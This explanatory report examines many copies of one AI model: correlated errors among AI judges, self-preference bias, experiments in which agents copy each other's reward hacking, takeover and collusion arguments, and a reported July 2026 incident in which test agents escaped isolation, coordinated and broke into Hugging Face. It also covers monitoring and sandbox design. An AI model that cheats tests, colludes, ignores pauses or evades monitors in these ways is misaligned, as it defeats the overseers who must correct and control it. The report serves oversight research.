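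Copies differ because their tokens are chosen at random, but they all draw from the same probabilities. If the weights make a wrong answer 90% likely, about 900 of 1,000 copies will give it. Changing the settings may not add much variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which a model's programs varied less than those in its training data, and changing the temperature or the prompt didn't fix this.

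The correlation between two copies' errors is 0 if the errors coincide only by chance and 1 if the copies always err together. For copies of one model, it depends on how much the error rate varies between questions. Suppose a model is wrong 90% of the time on a fifth of the questions and 5% of the time on the rest. Its average error rate is 22%, and the correlation between two copies is about 0.67. If the model instead had a 22% chance of being wrong on every question, the correlation would be 0, and a majority vote among enough copies would almost always be right.

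### How many independent votes a group is worth

In the 1960s, the statistician Leslie Kish described how to allow for similar answers in surveys, such as those from neighbours. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the same formula to AI judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. A million copies would also be worth about 10, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

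| Copies | Votes if ρ = 0.01 | Votes if ρ = 0.1 | Votes if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

The formula describes averages and, roughly, votes. When one objection is enough to stop a piece of work, however, a fault gets through only if every checker misses it. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults, 0.1% of faults get through when their misses are independent, but 10% get through when they all miss the same ones.

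Copies probably fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose half of each copy's misses come from a gap in the weights, so no copy can notice those faults, and the other half are random slips. Three copies together would then miss just over 5% of all faults, and a thousand would still miss 5%.

### Different models often make the same mistakes too

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the comparison used only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. The models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

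Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated test-takers would match more often than these baselines suggest. But Kim and colleagues also found that models tended to agree more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared a basic design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and design.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a more careful measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The measure is 0 when two models agree only as much as independent models of the same accuracy would, and it also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though each model was compared only with those from other developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

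When many organisations rely on models that make similar judgements, they can all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but suitable applicants whom the models underrated in the same way also had little chance of an interview.

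Kohli measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

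All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature left the panel at about 2.2 votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on tasks like these. This comparison favours people, because their majority opinion defined the right answer. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the models were worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers.

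These studies compare different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling for online shops, comes closer to measuring copies. It used 21 judge configurations, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and changing the prompt added little compared with changing the family. At a correlation of 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.9 independent votes. Errors are probably even more strongly correlated between copies with the same weights and prompt.

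### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge can also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks were for the same answer, so its quality couldn't explain the difference.

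All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

A strong model may be right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers. Stronger models favoured themselves more, but much of that preference was justified. Most cases of a judge preferring its own wrong answer came from judges that were bad at the task, and longer reasoning before the verdict made these cases less common. In Kohli's test, reasoning made different judges' errors more alike, so it may make a judge fairer to other models' work without making its verdicts more independent of other judges' verdicts.

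A weak judge might also pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they accounted for about 90% of the total preference measured.

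Better models may not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models, and Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability didn't reduce the bias and could make it worse.

Some self-preference may come from a model making the same error when it writes an answer and when it judges one. If a model has learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, it will recommend the drug, and as a judge it will rank answers that recommend the drug above those that warn against it. Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this, and neither does using a different model as the judge if it has the same false belief.

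Goel and colleagues found evidence of this wider bias. They had nine models judge other models' free-text answers, using only the judges' own knowledge. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, with 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

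### What a copy can catch

A checker can verify work that it couldn't have done itself, because recognising a right answer can be much easier than finding one. A person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute or two, even one they couldn't have solved. Similarly, a copy can confirm a counterexample to a lemma by doing the arithmetic, even if it would probably never have thought of the counterexample. This advantage is largest when the checker can recalculate something or look it up, and smallest when it has to rely on the same judgement that produced the work.

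A fresh context also removes some errors. A working agent reads its earlier steps before writing the next, so a wrong assumption near the start can affect everything that follows. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment on other models in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A new copy that received only the settings and the raw results might well ask why so many answers were blank.

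A new copy is most likely to catch errors that came from the first copy's context, such as a misread file, a forgotten requirement or a bad plan that the first copy kept following. It is much less likely to catch errors that come from the weights. If the model has learned the wrong rule about notice periods, the new copy will approve a date based on that rule. An operator can correct some of these errors by giving the new copy a source that the first copy didn't have, such as the text of the relevant law.

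AI reviewers can be very good at judging other people's work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews by well-paid human experts. King and Worthington chose human reviews that journal editors and authors had judged unusually good, and the AI reviews were better on every measure they could construct. One of the judges was an AI, which might have favoured AI writing. But Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of blind comparisons.

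Other comparisons are less clear. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, favoured AI reviews on five of seven criteria. More importantly, the AI reviewers in these studies weren't checking work by copies of themselves, so the results show that a model can be a capable critic, but not how many of its own faults it would miss.

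### Debate and divided questions

Debate can help a judge that knows less than the models it judges. Two copies argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose weak points in the other's argument. The judge may then need to decide only whether one disputed step is sound. In the debates described earlier, agents instead revised their own answers and often did no better than a vote.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, using quotations from the story. The judges hadn't read the story. Weaker models acting as judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and people did so 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

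The judges in that experiment lacked information that the debaters had. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped in this situation. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, so their percentages may not apply to current systems.

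When copies share a false belief, debate has an advantage over ordinary review because one copy has to argue against the belief even though it holds it. But that copy can raise only the objections it can find. Goel and colleagues call debate a more promising approach to oversight, but they haven't measured how similarity between debaters affects it, because their similarity measure works on multiple-choice answers.

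An operator can also divide a question into parts that a weaker judge can handle. Suppose a report on a company contains 400 factual claims. A small model that couldn't assess the whole report can compare one claim with one source, and 400 copies can check all the claims at once. A person can then focus on the claims that failed.

Dividing a report's claims among 400 copies works well for catching errors within a single claim. But none of the copies would notice that the report leaves out a major lawsuit, or that two claims contradict each other, so another reviewer has to read the whole report. Dividing the work also doesn't make the copies independent. If they all misunderstand the same accounting term, they will approve every claim that depends on it.

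### Making the checks more independent

Using a different model as the checker is often the easiest remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation between nine judges would raise their combined value from 2.2 independent votes to 3.5. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven model families instead lowered it to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

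A panel may not beat its best member. In three of Kohli's four tests, the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the majority vote of nine judges, but the shopping panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its judges. An operator can compare a panel with its best judge by testing both on items with known answers. Among the more sophisticated ways of counting votes that Kohli tried, the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, so they aren't a substitute for using different judges.

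The case for using different models is stronger when the task is to compare competing answers, because this stops a model from ranking its own work. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels from several model families for this reason. But leaving out the model that wrote an answer isn't enough, since the remaining judges may still favour answers from models like themselves.

Differences between models can also help when one trains another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones specialised for each task. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes.

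Developers might be able to train checkers with different blind spots, but there is little evidence on how. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different basic design might not be enough to prevent it. A developer could train a reviewer on faults that its other models had missed, but someone would have to find those faults first.

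Formal checkers are far more independent, because they don't rely on a model's beliefs. Lean rejects an invalid step even if every copy of a model would accept it. People still have to check the main statements, as they do on Prove2Me. Most work can't be formally checked as a whole, but a program can often check parts of it, such as whether the figures in a budget add up or whether every quotation appears in its source. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar agents, recommends combining such rule-based checks with human review and differently trained judges.

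People can't review everything, and the cases on which models disagree are an obvious place to start. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 63% of the time when any judge disagreed and 91% of the time when none did. Gradient Institute advises treating unanimous agreement on a new or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign. Kohli's figures suggest that unanimity is still good evidence, though much weaker than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

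Reviewing only the disagreements would miss every error that all the models share. Checking a random sample of the work can show how common those errors are. If people check 300 randomly chosen items and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, whether the copies produced ten thousand items or ten million. This assumes that the people can recognise a fault. It is also a weak guarantee when a single fault could be disastrous, since 1% of ten million items is 100,000.

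## Could many human-level copies act together against people?

Copies with the same blind spot can all make the same mistake without communicating. Some writers worry more that a large population of copies could work together towards an aim people oppose, and that people couldn't stop them.

### Why numbers might be enough

Older arguments that AI could overpower humanity usually assumed a system far more intelligent than any person. Bostrom, for example, imagined one that could invent new weapons and hide its plans from everyone. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also do it, if there were enough of them. The argument has five premises:

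- Soon after a developer trains a human-level system, it can run a vast number of copies.
- Each copy can do anything that a skilled person could do remotely from a computer.
- The copies share an aim that requires taking power away from people.
- They can coordinate with each other, even when different companies run them.
- They can get enough money, equipment and human help to win, although they start without bodies.

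Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, which is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they already have. Karnofsky compares them to a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

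Most estimates discussed earlier suggest a smaller population at first, in the millions. That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a few million skilled workers with a common plan would still be a formidable opponent.

The premises about aims and coordination are the most doubtful, and Karnofsky doesn't defend them in this essay. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together against them. He argues only that the copies could win if they tried.

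Amodei makes a similar argument about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten actions for every one of ours. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His geniuses are also far more able than ordinary people, so this doesn't show that numbers alone would be enough.

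Amodei also considers copies that do exactly as they're told. A dictator or a company could use them to seize power, and the copies' shared aim would come from a person's orders. Training copies to be more obedient would increase this danger.

### Do the same weights mean the same aims?

Copies of one model start with the same dispositions, but each copy's goals depend largely on its context. One copy can bargain for the buyer of a house while another bargains for the seller. In the debates described earlier, two copies argued for opposite answers because researchers had told them to.

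However, if training leaves a model with a bad disposition, every copy has it. Suppose a model acts against its instructions in one context out of 10,000. A developer that tests 1,000 contexts has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Among a million copies at work, about 100 would be misbehaving. The harm those 100 could do would depend partly on whether they could influence the others.

Some writers think models will almost inevitably develop bad aims. They argue that a model trained to reach many different goals may learn to seek power in general, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei finds this too confident because it assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text.

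Amodei also doesn't accept the opposite view, that models will do what developers train them to do. Models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He thinks some future models could develop persistent, destructive aims for reasons nobody predicted, such as reaching a strange moral conclusion or imitating rebellious AI in fiction.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit has asked what should count as one AI. It could be a single running copy, all the copies with the same weights, or the character they play. A copy's own answer could affect what it tries to protect. A copy that identifies only with its own session might resist deletion, while one that identifies with all the copies might accept it for the sake of the group, as Shulman expected some emulated brains to do.

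### Would copies collude?

Karnofsky's argument holds only if the copies collude, meaning that systems which should check or compete with each other secretly cooperate instead. For example, a copy assigned to monitor another might see a forbidden action and not report it.

The researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can prevent even superintelligent systems from colluding. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion gets harder as the systems differ more in their knowledge, situations and roles, especially if some of them audit the others or compete with them. Adding more systems can also make collusion harder, presumably because any one of them could expose the rest.

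Copies of one model are the worst case for this argument, because they vary so little. Critics add that copies might be able to collude without communicating. If a worker and its monitor have the same weights, each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do. Each might then conclude that they will either both cooperate or both betray each other, and so choose to cooperate.

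Drexler accepts that people sometimes have to treat a group of copies as a single source of information. But people can still limit what copies say to each other, or deny them a shared clock so they can't coordinate the timing of their actions. People can also restart a copy from a saved state many times, changing the situation slightly, to see when it misbehaves. Drexler claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, even if many others fail. One critic who finds the general argument convincing still thinks two superintelligent systems in an unrestricted debate would almost certainly collude.

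This exchange was mostly about superhuman systems that nobody had built. Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary agents can start to misbehave together without elaborate reasoning about each other.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents can see each other cheat. Reward hacking means meeting the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. Vaid ran 17 experiments, all preregistered, with the design and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments had 20,111 agents in total, or about 12,400 after removing repeat counts from two experiments with several rounds.

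Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test passed only if the program returned a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to write code for specific test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer for that test.

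Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could also read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The table shows results from three further experiments in which Vaid varied what agents saw.

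| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid's main explanation for the cheating is that agents treat acceptance as permission. But a third of the agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, so permission can't be the whole explanation. Agents could also see in the record a method that worked on a test they couldn't pass honestly.

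In the first round of one experiment, 33% of the agents in teams cheated although the record was still empty, so they had no example to follow. They had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence in the team instructions. When agents working alone received the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did, so being in a team didn't cause the first cheats.

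Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the others, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when Vaid repeated the test with a different problem, none of the agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

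Cheating could also carry over to later tasks. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%, so most of the effect depended on keeping the same context.

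Models differed a great deal. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated without seeing an accepted cheat and 86% did after seeing one. The same change raised the rate for gpt-5.6-terra less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This ranking may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

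The agents in these experiments broke a rule about tests, which is very different from trying to take power from people. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. Still, the results are a serious problem for anyone who judges a model by testing one copy at a time. The same weights produced agents that nearly always followed the rule in one context and nearly always broke it in another, and the second context contained little more than another agent's work.

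### Agreement without a reason to agree

Agents can also follow each other when there is nothing to gain. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes a study by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in *Science Advances*. The researchers gave each agent in a simulated group one of two meaningless options. Then they repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others had chosen and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree, but with most of the ten models, they tended to choose the more popular option.

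*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes this tendency with a formula from the physics of magnets. If *m* is the share of agents holding an option minus the share holding the other, an agent picks that option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2β*m*)),

where β is the "majority force", or how strongly the model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of a group hold one option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent picks that option 69% of the time and the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the agent picks it only 55% of the time and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is a β of 1.

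Full agreement requires a stronger force, because in a large group at least one agent is likely to stray. The force has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The force also gets weaker as groups grow. According to Öz, groups using Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement with up to about 30 agents, and those using GPT-4o with up to about 80. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it with 1,000, the largest number tested.

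These are old models, and stronger ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so current models may have higher limits. But the agents had no work to divide and no right answer to find. De Marzo told Öz that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The study does suggest that a large group could settle on a bad choice because each agent follows the rest. An incident in July 2026 gave much better evidence of how far agents can cooperate on a complex task that nobody gave them.

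### The Hugging Face incident

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

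OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hard test of hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than it uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

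Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Many had a task that was probably impossible, and they soon found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers, and most of those that joined the attack were looking for information about the scoring that would help them deceive the program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

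Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were highly organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to further agents. Some agents ended their own attempts early, giving up their chance of success, so that the rest could learn from the result. But coordination sometimes broke down, and some agents ignored requests to pause or interfered with others' work.

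Over 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board while the attack was growing joined it, though some agents recognised that it was wrong and refused to take part. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent trying to alert a person, and only three to six in which an agent considered it.

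OpenAI was slow to notice. Its agents had started leaving each other messages during training in May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs of this kind. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

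The incident is strong evidence that copies can coordinate, because hundreds of them did so for days without a person organising them. It is much weaker evidence that copies would have hostile aims. The agents were trying to pass a test and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They shared an aim because they had similar tasks, read each other's messages, and had been through training that rewarded some cheating. Context also mattered, as OpenAI found in a later test that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into systems during the same kind of task.

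### How close did it come to a takeover?

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies running secretly inside an AI company. Those copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the copies could gain control of how it developed new systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same AI systems.

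Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reaches a calmer conclusion, blaming failed safeguards in a research setting and finding no sign that rogue agents are about to take over. Some readers of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the test on isolated computers.

Engadget is right about the immediate cause, but that is only partly reassuring. Developers test their newest and most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, so a weakly protected research system is a likely place for serious trouble to start. The incident also wasn't the only one of its kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

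Cotra's scenario still requires several things that didn't happen in July: agents wanting to keep running after their task ended, hiding from people as well as from a scoring program, and winning over later models with different training. "More than halfway" is a personal judgement about how large those steps are, and nobody has a good way to measure them.

### What would stand in the copies' way?

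Copies need chips and electricity, and people can switch off a data centre. Karnofsky argues that AI systems planning a takeover would first try to secure computers of their own. They might persuade or threaten people into renting computers for them, or use a company's computers while appearing to do its work.

A small group of copies would be easier to hide than a large one. In the hardware estimate described earlier, each H100 chip ran about 50 copies of a fairly small model. At that rate, a million copies would need 20,000 chips, which use up to 14 megawatts of electricity before cooling. It would be hard to buy that much equipment without attracting attention. A thousand copies would need only about 20 chips, or a few servers. The most capable models need considerably more hardware, but a hidden group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face still seems far more plausible than a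 hidden population of hundreds of millions. A very large group would have to run mostly on computers that people believed they controlled.

The copies' lack of bodies is another obstacle, because they would depend on the thousands of people who maintain power stations, networks and chip factories. Amodei points out that AI systems could control existing robots and help design new ones, and that people often carry out the wishes of someone they have never met. But unless the copies had enough robots to replace the maintenance workers, they would need to keep them alive and cooperative. Building that many robots would take years at today's pace of manufacturing, and people would probably notice. This protection will weaken if companies automate much of the maintenance themselves.

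People would also have AI systems to help defend them. According to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026), Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyse the July attack, and reconstructed over 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calls for every defender to have broad access to AI.

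Karnofsky doubts that this balance of power would last if the defending systems shared the attackers' aims. The obvious worry is that defenders and attackers could be copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence from an attack that involved copies of the same model. They noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it. Vaid's results are more encouraging for using different models, because Claude Opus 5.5 kept reporting the faulty test in situations where most of the OpenAI agents cheated.

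People may also see warning signs and act before an attack grows too large. Karnofsky expects some signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Most stopped early the next day, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but it didn't learn that its agents were involved until nine days after the break-in began.

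## How can people oversee thousands of copies?

People can stop a team of agents only if they notice that something is wrong, and a large team does far more than anyone can read. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 28.7 hours. If each took one action a minute, such as running a command or editing a file, the team took about 1.7 million actions. One person reading each action for 30 seconds would need over 14,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Keeping up with the agents would have taken 500 people reading without a break. At the same rate, OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents would have taken up to 53 million actions in 88 hours, which one person working full-time would need about 230 years to read.

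Even a very rare fault is likely to turn up in so much work. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious damage, such as wiping the team's database. The coverage formula then gives about an 82% chance that at least one of 1.7 million actions will do such damage.

An operator can have a program do the reading, but people then have to spend time on its false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions would raise about 1,700 false alarms during the run, or one a minute. Even if it caught every damaging action, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Someone who has just dismissed several hundred false alarms may not check the next alarm carefully.

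### What people should read

The table compares some ways to use people's time during the 28.7-hour run. It allows 30 seconds to review each action and five minutes for each alarm, because the reviewer also has to look at what led up to the alarm.

| What people read | Items | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1.7 million | 14,350 hours |
| Actions that affect anything outside the agents' own computers, if these are 1% of the total | 17,000 | 144 hours |
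| Every alarm from a monitor with 0.1% false alarms | 1,700 | 144 hours |
| The alarms left after a second automatic check dismisses 95% | 86 | 7 hours |
| A random sample of 3,000 actions | 3,000 | 25 hours |

If people find nothing wrong in a random sample of 3,000 actions, the whole run could still contain about 1,700 faulty ones, so a clean sample is very weak evidence that the run has no rare, serious faults.

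A second automatic check saves the most time, but it will dismiss some real faults along with the false alarms. If each check catches 90% of the real faults that reach it, the two together catch 81%. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced the same trade-off with a monitor that looked for cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. UK AISI still treats the monitor's count of cheating cases as a minimum.

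Reviewing only the actions with outside effects makes sense if the agents' computers are well isolated. People can usually leave a mistake inside an isolated computer until the next day, but they need to check a message to a stranger right away. Isolation therefore prevents harm and also reduces the number of actions that somebody has to check immediately.

In the Fermat run, Lean could confirm the proof without anyone reading it, which is an unusual advantage. But a valid proof doesn't show that the agents followed their instructions while producing it, so Anthropic also had to monitor what they did.

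### Safeguards in the 1,000-agent run

Anthropic used several safeguards at once. Each agent's virtual machine was a sandbox with no internet access. It could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the shared files and the team's database. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor later reviewed all the team's actions. Martin explains that no single layer is enough to contain a team of agents.

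The sandbox limits what an agent can affect, even if nobody has foreseen the mistake. The classifier can stop an action before it does harm, but it has to work quickly and may receive only a small part of what the agent is doing. The later review can cover a long series of actions or compare several agents, but by then the harm may be done.

Checking each action in advance doesn't have to slow the team much. If a check takes two seconds and an agent acts once a minute, the agent loses about 3% of its time. If a person instead took 30 seconds to approve each action, the agent would work at two-thirds of its normal speed, and the operator would need hundreds of approvers.

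The right response to an alarm depends on how often alarms occur. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, it stops each agent fewer than two times in the whole run, which slows the work only slightly. Pausing the whole team at each alarm would halt it about once a minute. An operator might therefore block individual actions automatically and pause the whole team only for serious or repeated alarms. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring, likewise says that an alarm can lead to an automatic safeguard or to review by a person. It adds that many monitoring methods are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

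Several layers of safeguards help most when they fail in different ways. Two monitors that are copies of one model may fail in the same way. Blocking internet access is a useful addition to them because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Isolation can fail too, as Wijk and colleagues found when they investigated OpenAI's July test. An operator therefore has to test the barriers between agents and watch for traffic that shouldn't exist.

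*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what UK AISI changed after agents acted against real people during one of its security tests. UK AISI paused its riskiest security tests, tightened control of internet access, reconsidered how it designs tests and began monitoring them as they ran. Reviewing records after a test would have been too late for the people affected. UK AISI resumed most testing about two months after reporting the incident.

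### Searching hundreds of millions of records

People can find some faults only once they know what to look for, so operators also need to search old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, which are full records of agents' runs, and reported three cases in July. The scan had left out some transcripts from agents that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth case among them.

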